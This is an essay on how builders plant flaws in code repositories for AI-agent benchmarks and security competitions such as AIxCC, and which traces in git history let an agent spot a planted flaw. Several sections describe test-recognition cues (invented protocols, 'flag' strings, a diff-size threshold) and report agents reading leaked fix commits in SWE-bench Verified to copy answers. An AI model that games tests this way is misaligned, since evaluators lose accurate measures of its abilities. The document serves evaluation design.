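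AI agents now write many pull requests, which changes what a normal history looks like. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Other agents did much of the recorded reviewing, and people helped review only about 16% of the pull requests. Maintainers may have read more of them without commenting.

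*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a trend towards more review. Among repositories with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. This is consistent with the 61% figure, which is a share of pull requests rather than repositories, so a few very active projects can dominate it.

In projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. An unreviewed commit that only adds tests may therefore be routine in a project that uses agents heavily, while one that deletes a safety check would be harder to explain.

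### Three attacks on well-known projects

In 2003, Linux developers kept the kernel's official history in a system called BitKeeper, and a server offered a copy in an older system, CVS. That November, someone broke into the server and added two lines to the copy. The lines looked like a test of whether the user was the administrator, but they used one equals sign instead of two, which made the user the administrator. The change had no counterpart in BitKeeper, so a comparison with the official history exposed it. It also lacked the reference to an approved change that the other entries had. The mismatch proved that the change hadn't come through the normal route, and the code itself made an innocent explanation very unlikely. A similar comparison with the upstream would expose the extra commit in parcel.

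The attack on PHP, a programming language for websites, used names that developers trusted. In March 2021, someone pushed two commits to the project's own server, one under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and the other under that of Nikita Popov, a leading maintainer. The first commit's message described a typo fix, but its code let anyone who sent a specially made request run commands on a website's server. Other developers read the change and noticed the problem within hours. Nothing in the author field showed that the commit was forged, but its diff did not match its message.

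A contributor called "Jia Tan" spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, before adding a backdoor that was discovered in March 2024. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger studied the times of Jia Tan's commits. Nearly all had China's time zone, but a handful had eastern European ones and followed that region's switch between winter and summer time. Karty and Henniger suggested that the author usually changed the computer's time zone before committing but sometimes forgot.

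This is evidence of where the author might have been, though a careful attacker could have left the slips on purpose. It doesn't help identify which commit was harmful, because the harmless commits had the same pattern. The attacker hid the malicious program in test files in the repository. But a script that activated it appeared only in the release archives, so even an agent that read the git history perfectly would have missed part of the attack.

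### Attackers hide, but builders often don't

All these attackers had to get past maintainers, so they borrowed trusted names, wrote dull messages or did years of real work. A builder who commits a flaw as "dev" has no maintainer to fool and may not have thought about the log. Methods that catch only half of the hidden attacks might do better on these careless commits. They might also do worse, as the parcel example suggests, because Anomalicious relies heavily on build files and other sensitive files that a builder doesn't need to change.

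The known attacks are also a biased sample, because someone noticed each of them, and attacks that nobody noticed may have left fewer traces. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that they found so few cases because projects usually delete infected repositories or remove the malicious commits from the history.

The studies of vulnerabilities give rough figures for how often some cues accompany ordinary flaws. The attacks can't provide matching figures for flaws planted in test repositories, because the attackers wanted to harm users and had every reason to hide. Those figures have to come from the test repositories themselves.

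## How builders remove or disguise the insertion

Published descriptions of pipelines for planting flaws rarely report how often each cue appears in the finished repositories, but they do describe how the builders inserted the flaw and what they did with the history afterwards. Those details are enough to work out what an agent could see.

### Where isolated diffs come from

Some isolated diffs result from the builder's instructions. Wei and colleagues used a plain prompt that produced superficial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, even though it set a minimum number of files to change and tests to break.

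Qi and colleagues told the injecting agent to keep each edit small, localised, realistic and consistent with the repository's style, and to leave tests, build files and public interfaces alone. Small edits suit a benchmark that gives the tested agent the bug's location, but they also produce a diff containing only the bug.

They then had an agent disguise the bug by restructuring the code around it, for instance by adding a helper function between the buggy line and its caller. After each restructuring step, they checked that the same test still exposed the bug. In 400 cases of one bug type, the average patch grew from 65 lines after one step to 244 after ten, and the number of separate blocks of changes rose from 2.3 to 6.1. The number of changed files rose only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4.

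These patches are larger than parcel's two deleted lines but just as isolated, because every line belongs either to the bug or to its disguise. Wei and colleagues enforced similar isolation by restoring the changed files one at a time and rejecting the bug unless each restoration made at least one failing test pass. Every changed file therefore contributes to the bug, which rules out the unrelated files that an ordinary developer might have changed in the same commit.

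### Deleting the history

A builder who wants to get rid of the insertion commit can delete the whole history. Wei and colleagues do this before the repairing agent starts:

1. They apply the patch that contains the bug to the original code.
2. They apply a second patch that removes or weakens the tests that would catch it.
3. They delete the `.git` directory, where git keeps the history.
4. They create a new repository and commit all the files at once.

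Le and colleagues' study of patching benchmarks uses a similar set-up by default. For each case, a script clones the upstream repository, checks out the version with the bug and replaces the history with a single commit. Because the bugs are real, this hides the developers' later fix. In a repository with a planted flaw, the same step would hide the insertion commit and the clean version before it.

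Reducing parcel's history to a single commit would remove most of the cues in the log. That commit would add every line of the project, so no diff would single out the missing check. All the files would have the same date and author, and there would be no reviewed commits to compare with. The history would also no longer leak the answer, because no snapshot would contain the sixth check.

If the builder plants the flaw after creating the new repository, git will show the deleted check as an uncommitted change, or as a second commit if the builder commits it.

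Even after a builder deletes the Git history, the rest of the project can reveal the flaw. Five of parcel's readers still check the payload length. Tomas Lind's commit also added three lines to the changelog. If the builder leaves those lines in place and they record that all readers now check the length, an agent can compare that entry with the code.

Clues may also exist outside the project's directory. An earlier version of Le and colleagues' set-up kept the developers' fix in a directory that the agent could read. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a tool for processing data, using the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it. If the container for the parcel audit included an ordinary release of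 parcel, the agent could compare it with the version under audit in the same way.

Wei and colleagues openly let the repairing agent know that something was wrong by showing it the tests they had removed, with a message from a supposed user who was improving the test suite and had found that the code did not pass. The agent therefore knew which behaviour to restore, and deleting the history only kept it from copying the repair.

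Deleting the Git history may itself make an agent suspect a test, because a mature project with a single commit looks odd. But importing a source archive into a new repository also produces a single commit, so this is weak evidence that someone planted a flaw.

### Pruning or hiding the history

A builder can also keep the older history and remove whatever came after the starting point of the task. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes how Superconductor, a company that makes a workspace for coding agents, does this. Its benchmark asks agents to redo work from pull requests that the company has already merged, and some agents had found the merged solution in the repository. The company's clean-up has five steps:

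1. Keep the branch for the task and all the history that leads up to its starting commit.
2. Remove every remote (a stored link to another copy of the repository) and every other branch and tag.
3. Delete the temporary pointers that git leaves behind after some operations.
4. Expire every entry in the reflog.
5. Prune all the commits and files that nothing leads to any more.

If the builder stops after the second step, the solution may still be in the repository and reachable through the reflog. The company also blocked access to GitHub. When it reran the benchmark and audited the results, it found no references to the merged solutions or to any commit made after the starting point. Two agents, Cursor Auto and Cursor Composer 2.5, noticed that the history had been cut off and tried to fetch more.

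Pruning preserves much of what makes a repository look normal. The agent can still read years of commits, with their authors and pull request numbers. The missing remote is slightly odd, since an ordinary clone has one that points to the repository it was copied from.

But pruning does little to hide a flaw planted in its own commit. In the parcel audit, the starting commit is e41b7d0, and its parent still contains the deleted check. Superconductor's five steps would keep both commits. They would remove only the references to other copies of the code that still have the check, such as a release tag on a separate branch.

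Older history can reveal the answer even when the bug is real. Le and colleagues point out that when a bug is a regression, meaning something once fixed has broken again, an earlier commit may already contain the answer. Pruning the later commits would not remove that earlier commit.

Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Three supply code without a repository, and six of the other ten keep the full history. SWE-bench removes remotes and tags, expires the reflog and deletes unreachable commits for its Python tasks, but only removes the remote for tasks in other languages. PatchAgent deletes the history from the copy where it applies patches, but not from the copy the agent reads.

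People may still use an old version of a benchmark after its maintainers have cleaned it. Jain explains that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, copied SWE-bench's environments before the benchmark's maintainers began stripping later commits from them.

Cursor hides the history only while the agent works. It removes the `.git` directory, creates a repository with a single commit, and puts the original history back when it scores the result. The agent sees what it would see after a permanent deletion, so the same clues remain in the code and the documentation. Restoring the history lets the project's tests run as usual, including any that depend on it. The builder has to store the original history somewhere the agent can't reach.

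Jain doesn't recommend removing the history from every evaluation, because some are meant to measure how well an agent uses the context of a real project. The parcel audit might be one of those, since a human auditor would probably read the log and removing it makes the task less realistic.

### Undoing an old fix

A builder can bring back a flaw that the project's developers have already fixed instead of inventing one. Wei and colleagues instructed their injecting model to search the commit log for messages with words such as "fix", "crash" or "error", and to look for improvements to the core code that it could reverse. The model can restore a whole file to an old version, restore only certain lines, or combine pieces of several old commits. It then makes the smallest adjustments needed for the program to run, and weakens the tests.

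They also prohibited the model from leaving the most obvious traces, including comments that mentioned introducing a bug or contained the correct code. It had to delete tests rather than comment them out, because a commented-out test would show the repairing agent what had been there.

Reintroducing an old bug makes the planted flaw more natural, because a real developer once wrote code like it. The flaw may also be less isolated in the diff. Restoring a whole file undoes every later change to that file, so the diff can include removed features and old formatting along with the flaw.

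Wei and colleagues got their best training results when they combined this approach with removing large pieces of code. Removal alone did worse, and the plain prompt did worst, though they describe the differences as subtle. These results measure how useful the bugs are for training, and a bug can be useful even if an agent would easily recognise it as planted.

Undoing a fix reveals the answer especially clearly if the builder keeps the history. The log still contains the original fix, often with a message explaining the problem, and the insertion commit roughly reverses that fix. Parcel's insertion commit does this on a small scale, reversing one sixth of Lind's commit. An agent that checks the git history of those lines will see that Lind added the check and "dev" removed it.

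Real developers also reverse commits, but git's default message for a reversal names the commit it undoes, and developers often add a reason. A reversal of a safety fix that includes neither is harder to explain. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting the history afterwards, so their pipeline uses both methods.

When a builder reintroduces an old bug, the fix remains in the public project even if the builder deletes the test repository's history. A model that remembers the upstream code may reproduce the fix without reading the log, which is one disadvantage of reintroducing an old bug instead of planting a new one.

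### Letting a new feature cause the bug

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the way ordinary bugs arise as side effects of useful work. They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 a copy of a real Python project and asked it to choose and build a new feature without breaking anything. If at least one of the project's existing tests then failed, they kept the result as a bug for other agents to repair. If all the tests passed, they had the agent keep changing the code until one failed.

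For comparison, they asked the same kind of agent to introduce a bug deliberately. The sizes in the table are averages.

| | Deliberate bug | Bug from a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the patch, in tokens | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added | 12 | 416 |
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Repaired by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Repaired by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

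The feature patches were about ten times as large as the deliberate ones, so an agent that opened a feature commit would have far more to read and would also find an ordinary reason for the commit.

The bug is less well hidden than the patch's size suggests. In a more detailed count by Sonwane and colleagues, the average feature patch contained 233 lines of documentation and 207 lines of code, and about half of the files it touched were new. An agent looking for the cause of a failure could skip most of the documentation and start with the changes to existing code.

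Some of the difference between the two groups comes from the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intent. The feature prompt required related changes in at least two files. The deliberate prompt allowed changes to several files but didn't require them, and it specified subtle bugs that a programmer would need a debugger to diagnose. A builder could request a deliberate bug inside a large feature, and it might look much like an accidental one.

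The evidence that accidental bugs make better training data is also modest. Sonwane and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified and trained it further on 1,200 successful repairs. Repairs of deliberate bugs left the score at 49.9%, while repairs of feature bugs raised it to 51.9%, a gain of about ten tasks out of 500. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on feature bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

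The builder also gives up control over what kind of flaw appears, and can't count on getting a specific one, such as a missing length check. One agent added a new category to Faker, a library that generates made-up data, and broke a test that expected a fixed list of categories. In another case, a test for a colour scheme for displaying code failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving the contrast. In both cases, the code no longer matched an outdated test, which is not a dangerous defect.

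Another clue is that every bug in the collection breaks an existing test, so an agent can often find the bug by running the tests, without looking at the history. This suits a repair task, but it would make an audit like parcel's too easy. The builder could delete the failing test, but would then have to hide the deletion too.

Wei and colleagues produce accidental mistakes in a different way. When an agent fails to repair a planted bug, they can give the resulting code to another agent as a new task. The code then contains the first agent's accidental mistake as well as the planted bug. They stop after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

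It is odd to ask whether an agent recognized a bug as planted when the builder chose the repository because it already contained that bug. The agent may read the commit and conclude, correctly, that its author made an honest mistake.

### Rebuilding the commits after an earlier flaw

A builder can also put the flaw into an existing commit and rebuild the commits after it. In parcel, the builder could alter Lind's commit so that it adds the check to five readers instead of six, and then reapply the later work on 64-bit timestamps. The flaw would appear under Lind's name, with a date in March 2024 and a pull request number. No snapshot would contain the sixth check, so the answer leak would also disappear. The commit message would still say the check was added "in all readers", which would make the omission look like an ordinary slip.

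However, the new commits can't have the old identifiers. Suppose parcel's developers also publish parcel-dump, a small tool with five commits. The second commit adds a function that prints record names and includes a length check. The builder removes the check from that commit and rebuilds the three commits after it. The identifiers below are invented.

| Commit | Upstream | Rebuilt copy |
|---|---|---|
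| 1. First version | 3fa91c0 | 3fa91c0 |
| 2. Print record names | 8b2d4e7 | d07c5a1 |
| 3. Add JSON output | c95e013 | 41fe8b6 |
| 4. Fix spelling in README | 07a6bd2 | 9e3350c |
| 5. Sort records by date | f41c8e9 | 2bb7f06 |

Commit 4 changes only the README, but it still gets a new identifier because commit 3 has one.

An agent with access to the upstream can find the first row where the identifiers differ, which is commit 2. The identifiers match up to the altered commit and differ from there on, so the agent can halve the search range with each comparison. Angular.js has 8,978 commits, and if they formed a single line, the search would take at most 14 comparisons.

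The agent could also ignore the history and compare the newest files in the two copies. If the builder changed nothing else, the only difference would be the missing check. This comparison works against all the methods described so far if the matching upstream version is available, but in a *BugPilot* repository it would show the whole feature along with the bug.

Without the upstream, the agent has to look for traces of the rebuilding. A commit message may quote the identifier of an earlier commit, and after a rebuild that identifier may not match any commit unless the builder's tool has updated it. A release tag or the reflog may also still point to an original commit and keep the old history in the repository.

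Signatures are a more serious problem for the builder. A developer's signature covers the contents of the commit, including its parent's identifier, so changing either invalidates it. The builder doesn't have the developer's private key and can't re-sign the commit as that developer. If the developers had signed all five commits of parcel-dump, only the first would still have a valid signature, and an offline agent could locate the altered commit from the signatures alone. In most projects, though, few developers sign their commits, so there may be no signatures to invalidate.

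The committer dates depend on which tool the builder uses to rewrite the history. After a rebase, the committer dates of commits 2 to 5 all fall on the day of the rebuild, so an agent that checks them will see a jump at commit 2. Git's filter-branch command also rewrites history, but according to its manual page, it preserves the original commit times unless the user's filters change them, so a builder who uses it may leave no trace in the dates.

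The builder can also set the dates by hand. Either way, the builder must delete the original commits. The filter-repo tool writes new commits, files and tags, then deletes the old history, according to its manual page.

A careful rebuild therefore removes nearly everything in the log that would help an agent recognize the flaw as planted, if the agent can't reach the upstream repository. Even visible traces of a rebuild are ambiguous, because developers rewrite their own histories for ordinary reasons. The flaw itself can still be easy to find. In parcel, for example, an agent could notice that Lind's commit message mentions all the readers but the diff covers only five.

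### Surrounding the flaw with generated commits

The remaining approach is to leave the insertion commit in place and add harmless commits around it. The organisers of one large security competition generated a history for their planted flaws, and some simple tests of models also use a generated history.

*Bad commit changes multiple files (app.py and config.py)* is a small example from GitKraken, which makes git software. A script creates two files with a debug setting switched off. It then makes three commits called "set debug off", "enable debug mode" and "add startup logging". The second switches the setting on in both files, and the model has to identify it as the commit that broke the build.

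The harmless commits in this history are easy to rule out because each adds a single comment and doesn't change the program's behavior. The one called "set debug off" leaves the setting unchanged, since it was already off. The prompt also specifies that there is exactly one bad commit, so the exercise tests whether the model can search a log, and the history doesn't need to look real.

A more convincing history would need commits that do plausible work, with believable dates and authors. If a script makes all the commits at once without setting their dates, their timestamps will be almost identical. Language models could write better changes than a script that adds comments, but one model's commits might share a recognisable style. For example, they might all be the same length or include far more documentation than the real commits before them.

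Generated commits that resemble one another can even help an agent. Suppose a builder adds 19 harmless commits and one insertion commit to a real history of 400, and none of the 20 has a pull request number. If nearly all the real commits have one, the agent can narrow the 420 commits down to about 20, though the insertion commit is still harder to pick out than it was alone at the top of the log.

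The harmless commits would also weaken some of the evidence that the flaw was planted. A late commit by "dev" looks less strange if "dev" has been updating the documentation and fixing small problems for three months. The builder would have to make those commits fit the habits of the upstream developers, or the agent could become suspicious of all of them.

A convincing test of a generated history would show judges real and generated logs and ask which was which. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on patches, pairing each of 700 of their injected bugs with a historical bug of similar size from the same repository. Two judge models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to choose the more realistic patch in each pair. They picked the historical patch 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

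The judges could recognise crude fakes. When the researchers added pointless helper functions or unnatural comments to 100 of the injected patches, the judges chose correctly 92.0% and 84.5% of the time. But on the main set, each judge changed its choice for roughly a third of the pairs when the researchers swapped the positions of the two patches.

This is good evidence that the code of an injected bug can look ordinary to a model. It is little evidence about histories, because Qi and colleagues withheld the commit metadata and matched the patches for size, which removed two cues that an agent would have. One of their injected bugs could pass this test and still stand out in a log as a late commit from an unknown author.

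### Cues that remain after each method

The table assumes that the builder uses one method at a time and that the agent can't reach the upstream. For methods that change only the flaw or the commits around it, the table also assumes that the builder commits the flaw on top of the existing history, as in parcel. Methods that change only the history don't remove the contrast between parcel's unchecked reader and the other five.

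| Method | Isolated diff | Date, author and review cues | Known fix in the repository | Cue it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the history | Gone | Gone, along with all normal commits | Gone from git, but may survive in other files | A mature project with one commit |
| Prune later commits | Still there | Still there | Later fixes gone, clean parent still there | No remote |
| Hide the history during the run | Gone | Gone, along with all normal commits | Gone if the stored history is out of reach | A mature project with one commit |
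| Undo an old fix | Often larger, but still there | Still there | In the old fix and in the clean parent | A silent reversal of an earlier fix |
| Let a feature cause the bug | Buried in a large change | Still there | In the clean parent, without the feature | A failing test and a lot of new documentation |
| Rebuild from an earlier commit | Part of an older change | Mostly gone if the builder preserves the dates | Gone if the builder deletes the originals | Missing signatures and outdated references |
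| Add generated commits | One change among several | Weaker if the commits are convincing | In the clean parent | Generated commits that resemble one another |

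## A security competition that planted flaws in real projects

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) planted flaws in widely used open-source projects and surrounded them with generated commits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help, usually by combining language models with older security tools. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven advanced to the final in 2025.

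The organisers varied how much of the change history the systems could see. In the semifinal, the systems received a series of commits. In the final, they received either a single diff or only the finished code. Comparing the rounds gives a rough indication of how much a record of changes helps in finding flaws, though the organisers weren't studying this, and the projects, flaws and language models also differed between rounds.

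### The semifinal's commits

For the semifinal, the organisers replaced each project's real history. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the new log began with one large commit that held the base project, followed by commits that the organisers had created or adapted, some from the project's own past. Only flaws in these later commits counted, and some of the commits were harmless.

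To score, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw, the type of security check that would catch it, and the identifier of the commit that introduced it. The organisers put at most one flaw in a commit and never spread a flaw across several, so each flaw had one correct commit. Real vulnerabilities, by contrast, often build up over several commits.

This format narrowed down where the flaw could be, because a system could concentrate on the changes made after the first commit. The log was probably less helpful for choosing among those changes. The organisers had prepared all of them, so an unfamiliar author or a late date would not identify the flawed commit unless the organisers had treated it differently from the rest.

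An earlier rule banned "diffing", or comparing different states of the code. DARPA dropped the rule when it decided to supply a git repository, and noted that its changes to the code and the histories would probably make many such comparisons less effective.

### A Linux flaw with a generated history

The *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) previewed DARPA's first example of a planted flaw. It came from the Linux kernel's code for TIPC, a protocol that lets machines in a cluster communicate. One function receives an encryption key in a message. It used to reserve memory according to one size given in the message and copy data according to another, so if the sizes didn't match, it could write past the end of the reserved memory. Developers fixed this flaw, known as CVE-2021-43267, in 2021 by adding checks on both sizes.

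The preview includes a reverse patch that brings the flaw back by deleting 18 lines and adding three. Most of the deleted lines belong to the two checks, so the diff is nearly as isolated as the one in parcel.

The organisers released a version based on Linux 6.1.54, with what AIxCC describes as a generated git history that includes both the vulnerability and harmless commits. They also added tests for the vulnerable function. Those tests could point to the flaw even if the history was convincing, because a comparison with upstream would show new tests for that one function. The organisers had no need to hide this, since they had already announced the flaw and promised that it would not appear in the semifinal.

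Searching the code without its history can leave many more candidates. DARPA says a fairly simple query in CodeQL, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, returned 60 possible vulnerabilities in Linux, one of which was the original flaw.

### How two teams approached the commits

Team Atlanta, a group of six institutions including Georgia Tech, considered comparing the supplied kernel with the upstream version so that its system could look at the modified code first. But the semifinal systems had no internet access, so a team would have had to include the right upstream version in its system beforehand. It could do that for Linux, which DARPA had announced, but not for a project that DARPA kept secret until the event.

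In the semifinal, the team used simple bisection to identify the commit. The system took an input that crashed the newest version and tried it on earlier commits, halving the range each time. Searching 100 commits this way takes about seven builds, though each build of a project as large as Linux is slow.

A system can bisect without reading a commit message or a diff, but it needs an input that triggers the flaw, so it has already found the flaw by the time it looks for the commit. According to AIxCC, the semifinal systems found 22 different planted flaws across five projects and patched 15 of them. Those results are therefore poor evidence that the systems used the history to find the flaws.

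Asking a language model to review each commit was not enough. In *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), Theori, a security company whose system earned the most achievements in the semifinal, points out that shortening a buffer, removing a length check or adding a function can be safe or unsafe depending on the rest of the program. In parcel, a model that saw only the two deleted lines could not tell whether the caller had already checked the payload's length.

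Giving the model the whole program was also impractical. Each system had four hours and $100 of language-model credit per project, and reading the Linux kernel once with the cheapest available model would have cost about $130. Theori was writing about 2024 models. An agent that can open surrounding files as needed has less trouble with context, but it still has to do more than read the diff.

### Full scans and delta scans

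The final replaced the series of commits with two kinds of task, defined in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). In a full scan, the system receives the modified project and has to find flaws anywhere in it. In a delta scan, it receives a base version and a diff, and has to find flaws that the diff introduces or reveals. The faulty code may already be in the base version. For instance, the diff might change a setting that makes existing vulnerable code reachable.

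A delta scan therefore greatly narrows the search for the flaw, while a full scan doesn't narrow it at all. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026*, a student competition that reuses the format, describes the full scan as having no localisation hint. Neither kind of task required the system to name a commit. A bare diff also has no author, date or review trail, so the final didn't test whether those cues would have helped.

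Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' records and the seven teams' code. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws, 33 in full scans and 30 in delta scans. In delta scans, the teams' systems generally narrowed their search to the diff and related code. Theori's system ran two agents on each diff, one on the complete diff and one on a version without the files the compiler didn't use.

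To judge how much the systems added to older techniques, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until something crashes. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and 15 of those were in delta scans. This suggests that the diffs helped, but some of the hardest flaws were in full scans, which could also explain some of the difference. One pdfbox task, for instance, contained four flaws that made the program hang and two that exhausted its memory. They were hard to tell apart, and the ones that were easier to trigger got in the way of the others.

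### Planted flaws came in smaller diffs

The size of a diff in the final could also reveal whether it contained a planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues list 32 delta scans. The 27 with a planted flaw had 163 to 1,407 changed lines, with a median of 455. The five without one had 3,232 to 1,019,782. Any threshold between the two groups, such as 2,000 lines, would have sorted all 32 correctly.

Four projects had deltas of both kinds, so the difference isn't just a matter of some projects being larger than others.

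| Project | Changed lines in deltas with a planted flaw | Changed lines in the delta without one |
|---|---|---|
| curl | 657, 881, 940, 1,252 | 51,469 |
| freerdp | 373, 498 | 20,605 |
| libavif | 1,407 | 3,232 |
| mongoose | 416, 470 | 1,019,782 |
| little-cms | no such delta | 8,072 |
| Eight other projects | 163 to 714 | no such delta |

The number of changed files also separates the groups. Every delta with a planted flaw changed at most 33 files, while every other delta changed at least 98.

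If planting had nothing to do with size, the chance that the five deltas without a planted flaw would also be the five largest is about 1 in 200,000. But five cases are too few to show that the threshold would work on other tasks. Suppose that 45% of the harmless deltas the organisers might have made were below the threshold. A sample of five would still contain none of those about 5% of the time. Choosing the threshold after seeing the sizes also makes the rule look better than it may be. (The text of the paper gives eight as the number of tasks without a planted flaw, but its table lists twelve, made up of these five deltas and seven full scans.)

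The harmless deltas look stranger than the flawed ones. A change of 455 lines could be an ordinary pull request, but the harmless curl delta changed 1,132 files. It was probably a long stretch of curl's real development, which the organisers supplied so that systems could look for unknown bugs. In parcel, by contrast, the insertion commit stood out because it was much smaller than ordinary commits. The competition's two kinds of delta seem to be distinguishable because the organisers made them in different ways. They could have removed this cue by choosing harmless diffs of a few hundred lines.

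A system could have used the size of a diff to predict whether it contained a planted flaw, but not to locate the flaw. Even that prediction would have improved little on assuming that every delta had a planted flaw, which would have been right in 27 of 32 cases. The practical benefit would have been the time and money saved by skipping the five large diffs. None of the real bugs that the teams found came from those five tasks, so skipping them would not have lost any of those findings.

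No account by the teams or by Zhang and colleagues describes a system that used size this way. The teams had little opportunity to discover the pattern, because DARPA kept the tasks secret until the round began and nobody could adjust a running system. A team could have noticed a similar pattern in the three practice rounds, if there was one, but using it might have been risky. DARPA's grounds for disqualification include gaming the scoring algorithm or the code on which the challenges were based. An agent that trained on thousands of tasks built like these could learn the threshold without anyone intending it.

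### Invented protocols and purposeless code

A reader can also recognise a planted flaw from the surrounding code. Five delta scans were based on curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, went through them in *AIxCC curl details* on daniel.haxx.se.

In one curl task, the organisers added support for an invented protocol, misspelled "totallyfineprotocl", and put a crude null-pointer error in the new code. Two other tasks had nearly the same error in two more invented protocols. The remaining curl flaws were in code that parsed an extra web header, in a new login method for dictionary servers, and in code that indexed an array by the current second without allowing for leap seconds.

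These additions look suspicious even without a commit log. An agent that knows curl would recognise that the protocols are invented, and could start with the code that handles them. This would help it locate the flaws. The names are also good evidence that the flaws were planted, because a real contributor has no reason to add a protocol that nobody uses. They suggest a test rather than a real attack, since an intruder would be unlikely to choose a name that draws attention.

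Some flaws had an even plainer label. Zhang and colleagues describe backdoors in curl, systemd and commons-compress that contained the string "flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the hidden text that a player must find to score. An agent that knows this convention has a strong reason to suspect that the task is an exercise.

Besides spotting suspicious code, systems had to produce an input that made the program crash. No system did this for two of the three null-pointer errors in curl, because a working input had to pass through encryption or similar transformations first. Stenberg found the curl flaws straightforward and thought that many current tools would find them, which may well be true if the tools only have to read the code.

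curl's tasks may also be cruder than the others, as Stenberg acknowledges. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* gives the organisers' notes on four flaws planted in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux. Two of them appear in code that an experienced reader might question. One is in a new prefix for device rules that does the same job as adding an asterisk. The other is a "poorly obfuscated backdoor" in a block of confusing code with no legitimate purpose.

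The other two flaws in systemd reimplement old bugs in which the program frees the same memory twice. In one, a function doesn't clear a variable after freeing the memory it points to, although systemd's other code expects the function to do so. Like parcel's unchecked reader, the function stands out from the code around it, but a real developer had made a similar mistake.

One flaw may have come with a largely genuine change. Zhang and colleagues date the base version of the log4j task to July 2013, around the time log4j's developers added the feature behind the Log4Shell vulnerability. The planted flaw is of the same general type. If the organisers reused the original change, the code would look natural. However, a twelve-year-old base version would still look odd in a 2025 task, and a model would probably recognise such a famous vulnerability.

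### Real bugs beside the planted ones

The final gives much less support to the idea that a planted flaw is the only defect in the code. Across ten projects, the seven teams found 25 bugs that the organisers had not planted, and they patched 12 of them. Zhang and colleagues list 23 of the 25 in tasks that also had planted flaws.

One curl task had two planted flaws and three real bugs, so an agent that found all five and picked one at random would more likely have picked a real bug. The whole final had 63 planted flaws and 25 known real bugs, so 28% of the total were real. The true share is at least that high, because the count leaves out any real bugs that no team found.

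The planted flaws and the real bugs also overlap in type. In pdfbox, a library for reading PDF files, both included cases where the program ran out of memory, so an agent could not have told them apart by that symptom alone.

An agent may have to sort through a long list of possible bugs before it confirms any. Stenberg recalls that another tool, ZeroPath, had recently reported more than 600 potential issues in curl's current code, some correct and some not. He suspects similar lists were a real obstacle for the teams. If a system had reported both planted flaws in that curl task along with 600 other issues, the two would have made up about 0.3% of its list.

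The delta scans made this easier by limiting the search to a few hundred changed lines. Full scans and audits like parcel's have no such limit.

### The entrants already knew

DARPA announced publicly that it would introduce synthetic vulnerabilities, and it told the teams the same thing in its guides for both rounds. The teams therefore designed their systems for a test with planted flaws, so the results can't show how often an agent would have reached either conclusion by itself. They also can't show what an agent would do about a planted flaw if it believed the project was real, such as warning the user about a possible intruder.

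The scoring gave the systems no incentive to determine whether a flaw was planted. DARPA's rules for the final let a system score points for real bugs as well as planted ones, provided that it could make the program crash. Identifying a flaw as planted earned no extra points.

The systemd backdoor came closest to testing whether an AI could recognise a planted flaw. AIxCC explains that the organisers wanted to see whether an AI would recognise that the code served no legitimate purpose and remove it. Zhang and colleagues later tested two simpler repair agents on the competition's flaws, and cite this backdoor as an example of one that such agents can fix by deleting the code. But they had given the agents an input that triggered each flaw and a report of the resulting crash. An agent could delete the code because the report pointed to it, without considering who had put it there or why.

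## How often agents consult repository history

The AIxCC teams built their systems around commits and diffs that the organisers supplied. An ordinary coding agent gets a task and a directory, and largely decides for itself whether to look at the history. The best evidence of what agents choose comes from transcripts of coding benchmarks. The bugs in those benchmarks occurred in real projects, and the agents that searched the history were usually looking for the fix commit, the one that repaired the bug.

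### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, an issue on SWE-bench Verified's GitHub page showed that the benchmark's repositories still held commits made after the version the agent had to repair, and that agents were reading them. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, Claude 4 Sonnet found that later versions had fixed the bug, then applied the same fix.

The maintainers' code for removing the later commits missed some, and they have since fixed it. They believed the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but the only evidence they cited was a quick preliminary search.

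Later that year, CAISI, the centre for testing AI models at the US standards agency NIST, searched its own logs of five models that had each attempted 498 tasks once. A language model searched the transcripts, and people checked the cases of successful cheating it reported. Claude Opus 4 sometimes opened later commits, but CAISI found no case in which it opened the one that fixed the bug it had been given. In one run, Claude searched the commit log for a string of numbers from the tests and found a 2019 commit that changed how the tests handled the same problem. OpenAI's o3 read newer code in two tasks, but got it from the internet. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

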